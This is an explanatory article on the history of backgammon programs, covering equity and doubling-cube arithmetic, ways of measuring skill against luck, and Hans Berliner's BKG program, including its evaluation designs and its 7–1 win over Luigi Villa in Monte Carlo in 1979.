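# How backgammon programs passed the best human players, from BKG 9.8 in 1979 to today

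## How backgammon is played and how strength is measured in it

Backgammon is a board game for two players, part race and part fight for position. Each player tries to be the first to move fifteen checkers around a track and off the board. On each turn, a player rolls dice to determine how far the checkers can go, then chooses which ones to move. Programmers have worked on the game since the 1970s. In July 1979 a program, BKG 9.8, beat the reigning world champion 7–1 in a short match. Programs that could match the best human players over a long series arrived only in the 1990s, and clearly stronger ones came later. A weaker player can beat a champion 7–1 mostly because of the stakes and the dice.

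### The track, the checkers and the dice

The board has twenty-four narrow triangles, called points, in four quadrants of six. The two sides travel in opposite directions. Each player numbers the points backwards from the end of their own route, so the last six, the player's home board, are numbered 6 down to 1. In the standard layout, given in GNU Backgammon's *Rules of the Game*, each side starts with two checkers on its 24-point, five on its 13-point, three on its 8-point and five on its 6-point. Each side's checkers therefore have 167 steps to travel in total.

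A player rolls two dice and moves either one checker forward by both numbers or two checkers by one number each. A double counts twice, so 6-6 gives four sixes. A checker may land anywhere except on a point where the opponent has two or more checkers. Two checkers on the same point are therefore safe, and they also block the opponent. No roll can carry a checker past six blocked points in a row.

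A checker alone on a point is called a blot. An opposing checker that lands there "hits" the blot and sends it to the bar, the ridge down the middle of the board. The hit checker must then re-enter at the far end of the track, in the opponent's home board, on an open point that matches one of the dice. Its owner cannot move any other checker until it does. While the opponent holds all six home points, the player on the bar loses every turn. Much of the skill lies in deciding when to risk a blot now for a better block next turn.

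Once all fifteen of a player's checkers are in the home board, the player can begin bearing off, which means removing them according to the dice. The first player to remove all fifteen wins. If the loser has not removed any, the win is a gammon and counts double. If the loser also has a checker on the bar or in the winner's home board, the win is a backgammon and counts triple, but this is rare.

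### The doubling cube and equity

Players who want to bet on the game use a doubling cube, a large die marked 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent can concede the game and pay the current stake, or accept and play on for twice as much. A player who accepts takes the cube, and only that player can offer the next double.

The basic rule for accepting follows from a line of algebra. Let the stake be 1 and let p be the chance that the player facing the double goes on to win. Conceding costs 1 point for certain. Accepting wins 2 points with probability p and loses 2 with probability 1 − p, so it is right to accept when

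2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ −1,

which simplifies to 4p ≥ 1, or p ≥ 25%. Bell, in *Cube Theory*, treats it as a bet: the player who accepts risks one extra point (losing 2 instead of 1) to gain three (winning 2 instead of losing 1).

The 25% rule leaves out the value of owning the cube. In one of Bell's examples, White has a 72% chance of bearing off the last two checkers this turn, and if White fails, Black has a 72% chance of doing the same. Black wins only 28% × 72%, or about 20%, of the time, so under the rule Black should concede. But whenever White fails, Black can redouble, and White should accept with a 28% chance of winning. Black's average result after accepting the first double is therefore −0.95 points, slightly better than the −1 for conceding. With gammons again set aside, Janowski's *Take-Points in Money Games* puts the minimum winning chance needed to accept a double in real positions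 between 25%, which applies if owning the cube is worth nothing, and 20%, which applies if it is worth the theoretical maximum.

To account for gammons, players use equity, a player's average gain or loss from a position as a multiple of the current stake. Suppose a player wins 60% of the time (45% single games and 15% gammons) and loses 40% (30% single games and 10% gammons). The wins add 45% × 1 + 15% × 2 = 0.75 and the losses subtract 30% × 1 + 10% × 2 = 0.50, so the equity is 0.25, a quarter of the stake in the player's favour.

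A player can be the favourite while winning fewer than half the games. One who wins 40% of games, always with a gammon, and loses only single games has an equity of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.2. Gammons can also make accepting a double a mistake even when the player meets the 25% rule. Bell describes a player facing a double who wins 30% of the time (10% gammons) and loses 70% (25% gammons). The player's equity is −0.55 at the current stake and −1.10 at the doubled stake, which is worse than the −1 from conceding unless owning the cube makes up the difference.

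All this applies to money play, where every point is worth the same. In match play, the first side to reach a set number of points wins and any surplus is worthless, so the value of a point depends on the score. Programs therefore convert points into match-winning chances. *Overall rating*, a page in the manual of the free program GNU Backgammon, gives the example of a seven-point match, in which winning one point in the first game raises a player's chance of winning the match from 50% to 56%. The cube can end a seven-point match in a single game, because a gammon with the cube at 4 is worth eight points.

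### Why judging positions matters more than looking ahead

Programs for chess and checkers grew strong largely by searching many moves deep. Dice make this much harder in backgammon. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, which make 21 distinct rolls because 5-3 and 3-5 are equivalent. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, put the average number of legal plays at about 20 per roll. One turn can therefore go about 21 × 20 = 420 ways, compared with 30 to 40 in chess and 8 to 10 in checkers. Two turns give about 176,000 continuations, and three give about 74 million. A chess program can also skip replies that no sensible opponent would choose, but a backgammon program has to average over all the rolls because they are random.

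Nor can a program look up the answer, except in simple endings. Tesauro cited an estimate of more than 10^20 possible positions.

A backgammon program's judgement lies in its evaluation function, which gives each position a number for how good it is. In the simplest design, the program lists every legal play for the roll, evaluates the position each play would leave, and picks the play with the highest number. Stronger settings look a turn or two further ahead before evaluating. Programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is one turn by one side, but they don't all start counting from the same number. Evaluation without this further lookahead is 0-ply in GNU Backgammon and 1-ply in Snowie, a commercial program from 1998.

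Equity estimates have to be accurate, because good plays often differ only slightly in equity. eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that many players now use as their standard, analyzed a 2012 tournament final in *Neil Kazaross vs. Gary Bauer*. The match began with a roll of 5-3. The best play, which makes a block in the home board, has an equity of +0.086, and the second-best has +0.037. A program that misjudged either position by a twentieth of a point could get the opening move wrong.

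### How the dice hide skill

Better judgement shows in the score only over many games. *Quantifying Backgammon Skill* (Bower, 2001) gives a rule of thumb that the standard deviation of a money session is about 3√N points over N games, so luck alone typically moves the score by around 30 points in 100 games.

The standard deviation of 3 points per game is an empirical estimate. Gary Wong, a computer scientist answering a newsgroup question from Müller (1999, *statistics*), had found a variance of 8.4 in several hundred of his own games and rounded it to 9, whose square root is 3. From this he calculated that two equal players should finish within 59 points of each other 95% of the time after 100 games, and within 186 points after 1,000. He warned that the approximation is poor for very short sessions, because the cube occasionally produces very large single results, but thought it adequate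 from about fifty games on.

Now suppose one player really is better by 0.1 points per game (ppg). After N games the expected lead is 0.1N points, and luck has a standard deviation of 3√N. The usual test for ruling out chance asks for a lead of two standard deviations:

0.1N = 2 × 3√N, so √N = 60 and N = 3,600.

Establishing an edge of 0.1 points per game (ppg) takes 3,600 games. Even that may not be enough, because the expected lead of 360 points is only an average, and about half of all such series would end with a smaller one. An edge of 0.25 ppg needs 576 games, and one of 0.5 ppg needs 144. Halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed.

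Measuring strength by matches is no quicker. Bower estimates that it takes around 400 matches to show that a player with a 55% chance of winning each one is the favourite. In *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, the mathematician Zare (2000) imagined a program that wins 60% of one-point matches against him, a large advantage by backgammon standards. It would still lose a 25-match series about 15% of the time.

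### Subtracting the luck

Few people will play 3,600 games to compare their strength, so players look for ways to get more information out of each game. One way is a rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice and averages the results. The average is an estimate of the position's equity. Players can compare these estimates to judge which of two plays was better, though the program's own errors affect the results.

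Luck with the dice also affects the results. With the cube in play, the average result over a hundred games has a standard error of roughly 3/√100 = 0.3 points, six times the gap between those two opening plays. To correct for this, analysts estimate how lucky each roll was and subtract that luck from the result. In *A Measure of Luck*, Zare (2000) defines the luck of a roll as the equity of the best play available after it, minus the equity before it. Suppose a player stands at +0.3, rolls a number whose best play is worth +0.5, and then chooses a play worth only +0.4. The luck was +0.2 and the error was 0.1. Over a whole game these quantities add up, so the result always equals the net luck plus the net difference in errors.

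Montgomery (2000), in *Variance Reduction*, shows the method on a position small enough to check by hand. Blue wins immediately by rolling a double, which happens one time in six. Otherwise White rolls and wins three times in four. Blue's chance of winning is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%. A double raises that chance to 100%, so its luck value is +62.5. Any other roll lowers it to 25%, a luck value of −12.5. White's roll then has a luck value for Blue of +75 if White fails and −25 if White wins.

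| How the game goes | Result for Blue | Blue's total luck | Result minus luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double | 100% | +62.5 | 37.5% |
| No double, White fails | 100% | −12.5 + 75 = +62.5 | 37.5% |
| No double, White wins | 0% | −12.5 − 25 = −37.5 | 37.5% |

If the estimates of luck were perfect, a single game would give the right answer however the dice fell. Real estimates are imperfect, but Montgomery reckoned that correcting for luck typically makes one game as informative as about twenty-five uncorrected games.

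A program's evaluations can be used to correct a test of those same evaluations without biasing the result. The program evaluates the position after each of the 36 possible rolls and takes the average as the value before the roll. It counts the difference between the value after the actual roll and this average as luck. These differences average zero over all the possible rolls, so bad evaluations make the correction noisy but do not bias it. Montgomery tried the method with luck values that were exactly backwards, and after thirty games the corrected average was 35.8%, not far from the true 37.5%.

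The same subtraction works for comparing two players. The actual result minus the estimated luck is the luck-adjusted result, which measures who played better without assuming that the analyzing program plays perfectly.

### Error rates, and three ways to divide them

The more common measure is the error rate, the average equity a player gives up per decision as judged by a strong program. It measures how well the player used the dice rolls, regardless of luck. Its weakness is that it treats the program's evaluations as correct. A program that analyses its own games with the same evaluations it used to play them will find no mistakes, and it will favour opponents whose play resembles its own. The GNU Backgammon manual gives an example in which the program's shallow setting grades a game between itself and the deeper setting, and the shallow setting comes out as the favourite.

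Zare applied both measures to one game, which the commercial program JellyFish won against Snowie. Snowie played better by 0.8 percentage points of winning chances according to its own error count, but JellyFish played better by 6.8 points according to the luck-adjusted result. Zare thought the luck-adjusted figure was probably further from the truth in that game because it still contained a lot of noise. Over many games, the noise averages out but the bias in an error count does not. This difference matters most when the players are about as good as the program judging them.

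Error rates from different programs are also less alike than they look. Ian Shaw explained the origin of the formulas in an exchange with Chow (2024), in *Re: Skill level names*. Snowie divided a player's total error by the number of moves made by both sides, while GNU Backgammon divides it by the player's own unforced decisions only. eXtreme Gammon's developer preferred GNU Backgammon's method but halved the result so that the figures would look familiar to people used to Snowie. This gives the performance rating (PR), which is the equity lost per unforced decision multiplied by 500, so a lower PR is better.

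The three measures give different numbers for the same play. If a player gives up 1.00 points in total while each side makes 100 moves, and 80 of the player's decisions count, Snowie's formula gives 1,000/200 = 5.0 thousandths of a point and GNU Backgammon's gives 1,000/80 = 12.5. The player's PR is 500/80 = 6.25.

No fixed factor converts one program's error rate into another's. Shaw put GNU Backgammon's rates at at least double Snowie's, whereas GNU Backgammon's manual reports an average ratio of 1.4 over about 300 matches. The programs also differ in which decisions they count. According to its help text, reproduced in Koca's *Another issue with excluding "obvious" moves from the PR calculation* (2017), eXtreme Gammon leaves out plays where the best and worst choices differ by less than 0.001, and cube decisions where not doubling is correct by 0.2 or more. GNU Backgammon's threshold for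 cube decisions is 0.16, according to *Statistics model*, part of the documentation for blunderDB, a program for storing matches.

Chow objects to leaving out forced moves. A player stuck on the bar has few decisions to make, so an earlier mistake is divided by a smaller number and the PR comes out worse only because of bad dice. The complaint is fair, since PR is meant to exclude luck but is still slightly affected by it.

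### A match taken apart: Las Vegas, 2012

The final that began with that 5-3 was played in Las Vegas on 22 April 2012. Neil Kazaross beat Gary Bauer 17–8 in a match to 17 points, and eXtreme Gammon's analysis measures both the errors and the luck.

Bauer made one of his errors in the first game by accepting a double from Kazaross. His chance of winning, about 30%, seemed high enough to accept, but Kazaross would also win a gammon in 32% of games. Bauer would lose an average of 1.172 points by accepting and only 1 by conceding, so the error was 0.172 points.

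| | Kazaross | Bauer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 11 | 36 |
| Total equity lost | 0.997 | 3.094 |
| Performance rating | 1.87 | 6.42 |
| Match-winning chances lost through errors | 4.60% | 14.81% |
| Luck, in match-winning chances | +37.02% | −37.02% |

Kazaross's chance of winning rose from 50% at the start of the match to 100% at the end. The difference in errors accounts for 10.2 of those 50 percentage points and luck for 37.0. The remaining 2.8 presumably arise because the program's estimates don't match exactly from one move to the next. Kazaross played much better than Bauer, but about three-quarters of his gain came from the dice. Subtracting luck from his 100% leaves 63%, and the error count alone would make him a 60% favourite. Either way, Bauer could have played exactly as he did and won the title fairly often.

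That is normal for backgammon. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, which draws on 3.3 million online matches, reports that a player who is better by 10 PR points, more than twice the gap in Las Vegas, wins between 59.7% and 73.4% of matches, depending on match length.

A PR from one match is only a sample, since some matches pose harder problems than others. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, used a database of his own online games to estimate the margin of error for a player's PR in a 17-point match, with about 230 decisions per player. He put it at about 2.5 either way, or about 1.6 for a very strong player. If those margins roughly fit the two finalists, the margin of error for the difference between their PRs is about 3 points, and the observed difference was 4.55. Their decisions are therefore reasonable evidence that Kazaross was the stronger player, which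 the 17–8 score alone could not have established.

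## BKG: a program built from hand-written judgement, 1974 to 1979

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to backgammon from chess. He won the world correspondence chess championship in 1968 and later spent six years on a program meant to play chess the way a master does. He most wanted to understand how a program can assign a sensible value to a position. Chess proved a poor game for studying this because a program's move depends on both its evaluation function and its search, and the search sometimes finds a gain that nobody programmed it to look for. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), Berliner explained that he needed a fairly complex game in which search was useless, so that the program's play would depend entirely on its evaluation. Backgammon was such a game because of the dice. He began writing BKG in 1974, when he was little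 more than a beginner at backgammon.

He had few rivals. MobyGames' *Backgammon* list of computer versions has entries for shared terminals in 1974 and 1975 and for home computers from 1976. By the end of the decade, shops also sold dedicated backgammon machines. *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, Bishop's 1979 report for the *Pittsburgh Press*, gives their price as $200 to $400. The early ones were crude. The backgammon writer Barclay Cooke demonstrated one for a New York department store in about 1975. In *The Computers* (1980), he recalled that it piled three checkers on its 1-point near the start of a game, where they could do nothing useful. In another game, it made a play that guaranteed it a triple loss.

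### One formula with fixed weights

BKG ran on a PDP-10, a mainframe computer. It chose its plays in the simplest way, by scoring the position after each legal play at 0-ply in GNU Backgammon's count. Until the end of 1976, the score for any position in which the two sides could still hit each other was a single sum:

V = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + cₙFₙ

Each F is a feature of the position, such as the danger to blots, and each c is a fixed weight for how much that feature matters.

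Much of the early work went into the features. Berliner's *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977) describes how the measure of blot danger developed. At first BKG treated every blot as equally exposed, even one that no opposing checker could reach. A later version took account of distance, which greatly improved the play. For example, an opposing checker three steps away hits with any 3, with 2-1 or with 1-1, which make up 14 of the 36 rolls. The final procedure ran to seven pages of code and also checked whether the landing places on the way were open and which rolls would hit two blots at once.

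Berliner made a similar change to how BKG measured blocking. The program originally squared the length of the longest unbroken row of blocked points, though a row of seven is no better than a row of six, and a broken row can still be hard to pass. He replaced this with a table covering every pattern of blocked points in the twelve spaces ahead of a checker. For each pattern, the table gave the number of rolls that would let the checker get past.

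BKG needed no judgement for simple endings. James Gillogly of the RAND Corporation calculated tables of the average number of rolls needed to bear off from a given position, and BKG looked up the answer. In one position, a play that almost no human would choose took an average of 2.739 rolls, compared with 2.748 for the obvious play.

Better features could not fix the formula's weakness, which was that a fixed weight can only express a feature's average importance. For example, no single weight is right for deliberately leaving a blot on a point in the hope of covering it next turn. Early on, when the opponent's home board is weak, the risk is often worth taking. As that board fills up, being hit does more harm and the risk becomes a bad one, though it may be worth taking again in a desperate position. In a pure race, the feature is irrelevant.

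### A formula for each kind of position

Berliner's next design sorted positions into classes, each with its own formula and weights. BKG had always scored pure races separately, and now it also divided the positions in which the sides were still in contact. Berliner reported in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977) that the play improved significantly, but a new kind of mistake appeared at the borders between classes.

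In his 1980 *Scientific American* article *Computer Backgammon*, he illustrated the problem with a roll of 6-5. Black has two checkers together on a point in White's path. Black can run with both, after which the two sides' checkers have passed each other and the game is a race. Or Black can move two other checkers and leave the pair in place, which keeps the blocking game going.

The following numbers are invented, to show how the program goes wrong. Both plays use all 11 steps of the roll, so Black's lead in the race is the same after either, say 12. Suppose the race formula counts only the lead. The blocking formula counts the lead, adds 20 for holding a point in White's way, and subtracts 8 for the risk of a hit when the pair finally leaves. The scores are:

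- Run: 12
- Stay: 12 + 20 − 8 = 24

The program keeps the pair where it is. But if White has only two checkers left to bring past that point, the pair is barely in White's way, the bonus of 20 is far too high, and Black should use the lead and run. The program can repeat the same comparison and stay each turn until the dice force the pair to leave under worse conditions.

Berliner first tried to repair the borders. Each class's formula picked the best play within its own class, and a separate calculation then estimated the winning chances after each of these plays and chose between them. In his example, White has a 6-1 to play. Running with one checker leaves a blot that 16 of Black's 36 rolls will hit. White wins 85% of the time if Black misses. If Black hits, White has a 2 in 36 chance of escaping, and then an even chance of winning. The total is

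20/36 × 0.85 + 16/36 × 2/36 × 0.5 = 0.48.

The same calculation for a quieter play, over all of White's possible next rolls, gives 0.57, so the quieter play is better. Berliner called the inputs very crude, but the method let BKG solve nine textbook problems it had previously got wrong. However, it needed a reliable estimate of winning chances for every class of positions, and those estimates were hard to produce for complicated positions.

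### SNAC: weights that change with the game

The third design did away with the classes. Berliner called it SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients, and introduced it in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (1979). The formula looks almost the same as the original:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each A, an application coefficient, is now a variable. It depends on some broad fact about the game that changes only a little from one turn to the next, such as how far the game has progressed or how ready a side is to attack. Berliner found dozens of useful features but needed only about six of these coefficients.

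In the 6-5 example, let the weight w run from 1, when White has many checkers still to bring past Black's pair, down to 0, when none are left. Staying now scores 12 + 20w − 8. The 8 remains because even one White checker can hit a blot. With two White checkers left to pass, w might be 0.2:

- Run: 12
- Stay: 12 + 4 − 8 = 8

The program now runs. If most of White's checkers still had to get past, w might be 0.8, staying would score 20, and the program would rightly hold its point. The choice switches at w = 0.4, where the two plays score the same, so a slightly wrong weight near that value does little harm. This fits Berliner's observation that the exact shape of the transition hardly mattered, as long as it was smooth.

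He named the old fault the blemish effect. When a small change in the position makes the score jump, a program that controls the change will hurry to make it if the score rises and put it off if the score falls. Chess programs suffer from it too. Suppose a program's formula rewards a king in the corner until the endgame and in the centre afterwards, and the endgame starts at a fixed number of pieces. The program may then avoid a good exchange because it would start the endgame and lower the score for its cornered king. Chess programmers now call this evaluation discontinuity (Chess Programming Wiki, *Evaluation Discontinuity*).

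When a formula multiplies one quantity by another, a program can improve the result by changing the wrong quantity. Berliner's example was a program designed to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration. If the pain is hard to relieve, the program can cut the duration, and therefore the product, to zero by ending the patient's life. Berliner called such a formula a suicide construction. BKG avoided this problem by using multipliers that a single play could barely change, or by fixing a multiplier at its value before the move.

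Some real scores appear in *Making Judgments* (1980), for a 5-1 that BKG 9.8 had to play in its 1979 match against the world champion, Luigi Villa. BKG was playing a back game, in which a player holds two points in the opponent's home board and waits for a late chance to hit. Its top choice scored 687 and its third choice 672. They differed on six terms:

| Term | Top choice | Third choice | Difference |
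|---|---|---|---|
| Containing White's rear checker | 177 | 131 | +46 |
| Attack | 37 | 21 | +16 |
| Strength of own home board | 96 | 110 | −14 |
| Defensive position | 246 | 260 | −14 |
| Long-term position | −2 | 11 | −13 |
| Safety | −12 | −4 | −8 |

(The differences add up to 13, not 15, presumably because of rounding.) The top choice left two blots in BKG's own home board. Safety had little weight because a player in a back game can often be hit without much harm. Berliner noted that without the back game, the safety term would have outweighed the attack term and BKG would not have left the blots.

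### Before and after

Berliner compared BKG 8.0, the best version without SNAC, with versions 9.5 to 9.8, which had it.

| Test | BKG 8.0 (1977) | BKG 9.5–9.8 (1978–79) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 45% | 66% |
| Points won against the best commercial machine | 56% | 78% |
| Points won against each other | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Matches against people | 0–2 | 3–1 |

The problems came from Tim Holland's *Better Backgammon*, an intermediate-level book. They usually had about three plausible answers, so Berliner treated a score of 33% as no better than chance. On that basis, BKG 8.0 was about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the SNAC version was about halfway. The comparison favours BKG 8.0 in one respect, because Berliner had used these problems to adjust it but not the SNAC version.

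The starting figure of 45% is puzzling, though. In 1977 Berliner reported a score of 34.5 out of 74, or 47%, for the program with classes. He then added estimates of winning chances, which corrected nine more answers. Unless those estimates also made some correct answers wrong, an earlier version had already reached about 59%, and SNAC's gain on this test was closer to 7 percentage points than 21.

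BKG 9.5 scored its 78% against the commercial machine over 100 games. Even if every game had counted for just one point, luck would typically move such a score by about 5 percentage points, so 78% is a clear win. BKG 8.0's 56% would be hard to tell from an even result if it came from a series of similar length.

In the series between old and new versions, the new program won 62.1% of the points according to Berliner's table, but 61.1% according to his text. The table is probably right, because its two shares add up to 100% and the *Scientific American* article repeats them. Winning 62.1% of the points means a lead of at least 0.24 points per game, and more if gammons and doubles raised the average stake. Berliner had earlier reported 64% for BKG 9.7 alone. He considered even a 60% share an extreme advantage.

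The new versions were clearly better, but it is less certain how much of the improvement came from SNAC, because they also contained 15–20% more information about backgammon. Berliner thought the added information could not possibly explain the difference. That is plausible given how little he had added, but he reported no test of the new knowledge with the old kind of formula.

Improving the program took relatively little work. BKG 8.0 took about 30 man-months, BKG 9.7 another 8 and BKG 9.8 another 5, for a total of 43.

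### The record against people before Monte Carlo

In spring 1978 BKG 8.0 entered the Carnegie Mellon University championships, where it lost its first two matches, against players Berliner described as weak, and was eliminated. In May 1979 BKG 9.7 played in a small tournament for intermediate players in Portola Valley, California, where it won two matches and then lost to the eventual winner. The SNAC versions' 3–1 record in the table includes the later win over Villa, so their record before Monte Carlo was 2–1.

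Five matches are weak evidence of a player's strength. An entrant exactly as good as the rest of the field would win its first two matches a quarter of the time and lose both a quarter of the time. The California result is consistent with a decent intermediate player, but an expert could have had the same result.

The textbook score suggests a similar level, since BKG 9.7 still missed a third of the marks in a book for intermediate players. Berliner called the program intermediate in 1977 and "Class A, or advanced intermediate" in 1980. Class A is a grade in American chess ratings, below expert and master. When he asked BKG to suggest a move for him, its suggestion was better than his own at least 5% of the time. But after six years at the game he was only an intermediate player himself, and in October 1979 he told Bishop that he was still slightly better than his program.

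## The 1979 match against Luigi Villa

BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa in an exhibition match in Monte Carlo on 15 July 1979, the day after Villa won the World Championship there. The match was to seven points for $5,000, and BKG won 7–1 in five games. Some later accounts put the match in June, including a reply to Taylor (1992) in the newsgroup thread *3 cheers! ....and a history question*. The mistake may go back to Berliner, who wrote in *Scientific American* that BKG played in Monte Carlo only a month after its May tournament in California.

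### The robot and the odds

The organisers announced the match before anyone knew who the human player would be. In *Big fish*, published in *The Spectator* in May, Taki (1979) wrote that a robot would play the winner of that summer's tournament. He thought the robot had no chance and expected the winner to be Jean-Noël Grinda, a French former tennis player, but Grinda lost in the first round.

The robot, Gammonoid, was about three and a half feet tall and had a screen that showed the board. BKG did its calculating on the PDP-10 at Carnegie Mellon, not in the robot, and Berliner operated the terminal in Monte Carlo that connected to it. He later wrote that the link was by satellite, while Bishop reported a transatlantic cable. Villa rolled his own dice, and the tournament director appointed an assistant to roll real dice for the program so that spectators could trust its rolls.

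Few people took the robot seriously. At the opening ceremony it was supposed to roll on stage to the theme from *Star Wars*, but it got caught in the curtain for five minutes. During the match it moved by remote control, occasionally spoke and bumped into things. Players knew the cheap backgammon machines sold in shops and assumed this one would play about as well. Journalists who played it during the week lost about 80% of their games, but Berliner doubted this would have impressed the experts even if they had heard about it.

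Paul Magriel, who had won the previous World Championship, put BKG's chances at 35–40%. He had supplied tables to guide the program's doubling in matches, so he was not a neutral judge, and Berliner thought he was too optimistic. After the match, Charles Leiserson, a student who worked with Berliner, told Henry Allen of the *Washington Post* that the team had expected to win 20% of the time. The website Afflictor excerpts Allen's report.

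Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 on BKG and 1 to 2 on Villa. Someone who bet $2 on BKG stood to win $3, which breaks even if BKG wins 40% of the time. Someone who bet $2 on Villa stood to win $1, which breaks even at 66.7%. The two figures add up to 106.7% because bookmakers set odds that leave them a profit. Scaling them back to 100% gives BKG

40 / 106.7 = 37.5%.

Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would beat a world-class player in about one of every three seven-point matches. The bookmakers gave BKG a three-in-eight chance of winning, so they rated it slightly above a good intermediate player but still expected it to lose.

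### The five games

The match began at 11 p.m. in a closed room. A television link carried it to another room with seats for 200, where Magriel commentated. Few people came at first, but the room was full by the end of the third game.

| Game | What happened with the cube | Points | Score (BKG–Villa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG doubled, Villa accepted | BKG 2 | 2–0 |
| 2 | BKG doubled, Villa declined | BKG 1 | 3–0 |
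| 3 | Villa doubled, BKG accepted and later redoubled to end the game | BKG 2 | 5–0 |
| 4 | Villa doubled, BKG declined | Villa 1 | 5–1 |
| 5 | Villa doubled, BKG accepted | BKG 2 | 7–1 |

In game 1, BKG doubled early and had almost won when a roll of 4-2 forced it to leave a blot. It could leave the blot on its 5-point, where 11 of Villa's 36 rolls would hit it, or on its 7-point, where 13 would. BKG chose the 7-point. The other play would have left two checkers back on the 9-point with no safe point nearby, and moving them would probably have left another blot.

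Some arithmetic shows why the greater immediate risk can be right. Let r be the chance of a hit later on if BKG makes the safer play and survives the next roll. Suppose also that the play BKG chose carries no later risk and that all hits do equal damage. The safer play is then worse overall if

11/36 + (25/36) × r > 13/36,

which means r > 2/25, or 8%. BKG's formula included terms for later risk as well as immediate risk, so it could make this comparison without looking ahead. Villa missed the blot and BKG won the game. Berliner thought that any expert would have made the same play without hesitation, but that people did not expect it from a program.

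**Game 2.** BKG doubled when it was only slightly ahead. The double made sense because any roll containing a 1 (11 of the 36) could swing the game heavily in BKG's favour, and if it doubled only after such a roll, Villa would decline and lose just one point. Villa declined the early double, hoping for better luck in later games. The watching experts admired the double but thought he should have accepted. Berliner later played the position out on the computer and told Bishop that they were right.

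In the third game, Villa built a strong position and doubled. BKG accepted, though the experts agreed that it should have declined. Villa was on his way to winning two points when unlucky rolls forced him to leave a blot as he was bearing off. BKG missed it, but two rolls later he had to leave another, and BKG hit that one. Once Villa's position was hopeless, BKG redoubled and took the two points. It now led 5–0, whereas declining Villa's double would have made the score 3–1.

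**Game 4.** Villa got ahead quickly and doubled, and BKG declined. Berliner considered it a close decision.

**Game 5.** BKG played aggressively at the start, and Villa hit two of its checkers. BKG settled into a back game, holding two points in Villa's home board. It then rolled the 5-1 whose scores Berliner published, and made the play that left two blots in its own home board rather than the obvious one of moving a checker from the 13-point to the 7-point. The spectators applauded because BKG would gain the time a back game needs if Villa hit a blot, and could cover the blots and build a stronger home board if he missed.

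Villa then doubled. He was four points behind and BKG needed only two more, so he had little to lose by raising the stake. BKG accepted, and the game could now decide the match.

A few turns later BKG rolled 2-2 and made the most disputed play of the match. It moved three checkers from its 22-point to its 20-point and one from its 3-point to its 1-point, giving up the back game to race home. Berliner praised the decision. BKG's home board was about to collapse, and without a strong board it could not contain a checker after hitting it. If it stayed, it would risk losing a gammon. He reported that the professionals watching agreed.

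Cooke thought the play was badly wrong. It left BKG 35 steps behind in the race with Villa to roll, and five of its checkers were still on the 20-point. He would have moved one checker from the 22-point to the 20-point and two off the 6-point. This would have weakened BKG's home board but kept both points in Villa's territory. He also thought BKG was in little danger of losing a gammon while it held the 22-point.

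The disagreement is over whether racing avoided enough gammons to justify the wins it gave up. At the doubled stake, BKG would win the match if it won the game, lead 5–3 if it lost a single game, and be tied 5–5 if it lost a gammon. Suppose it would win the match two-thirds of the time from 5–3 and half the time from 5–5. Turning a single loss into a win then adds 1/3 to BKG's chances, while turning a gammon into a single loss adds 1/6. On those figures, racing is right only if it avoids at least two gammons for every win it gives up. Cooke thought it gave up many wins to avoid very few gammons. In a 1991 newsgroup discussion, the backgammon player Marty Storer also called the play a blunder, and he suspected that the experts had praised it because of what happened next.

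BKG won the race. Its dice totalled 31 more than Villa's over their next twelve turns each. Berliner gives the standard deviation of one roll as 4.3, so the standard deviation of the difference over 24 rolls is 4.3 × √24, or about 21. A given side leads by 31 or more about 7% of the time. Even after that, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning. It then rolled 6-6, bore off its last four checkers and won the match.

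The two games that turned on late luck supplied four of BKG's seven points. If Villa had won both at the doubled stake and the other three games had gone the same way, he would have been leading 5–3. (That is only a rough guide, since both sides would have used the cube differently at other scores.)

### Who played better

Berliner went through the games at Carnegie Mellon a few weeks later and concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". As part of his analysis, he ran BKG on the 80 positions in which Villa had made an unforced play. BKG chose the same play as Villa in 51 of them, or 64%. Berliner judged BKG's play clearly better in one of the 29 disagreements and clearly worse in seven. He left the other 21 for stronger players to judge.

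Berliner also counted BKG's mistakes. In 73 unforced situations it made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, about one in nine. Only one came when it was likely to matter. The others were technically wrong, but an opponent could rarely have exploited them. Berliner found no serious errors by Villa, which is a little generous, since he agreed that Villa should have accepted the double in game 2.

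Berliner's count of the champion's errors is not very reliable, because he was an intermediate player and admitted that he was not fully qualified to judge many of the plays. Storer, who remembered seeing the games in print, was willing to bet that BKG had made more than eight mistakes.

Two leading players published criticisms of specific plays. *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon* (Woolsey and Goulding, 1982) discusses a position in which BKG had a 5-4 to play and moved two of its three checkers off the 13-point, or midpoint. This made a useful blocking point but left a blot on the midpoint. Even if the opponent missed the blot, BKG would have to use its next turn to rescue it, and its two rearmost checkers would lose their landing place on the way home. Most good players would have kept the midpoint.

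In the second position, BKG rolled a 4-2 and moved two checkers deeper into its home board, leaving a tidy position with no blots. But 16 of its 36 possible rolls next turn (those with a 5 or a 6 and no 2) would force it to break up either its own 6-point or the point it held in White's home board. A good player would have accepted an untidy board for a turn to have a spare checker to move.

Woolsey and Goulding blamed both mistakes on BKG's lack of lookahead. The 4-2 in game 1 shows that BKG could sometimes allow for later trouble without lookahead. It could do so when Berliner had written a term for that kind of trouble, as he had for the risk of having to leave a blot, but he could not write a term for every kind.

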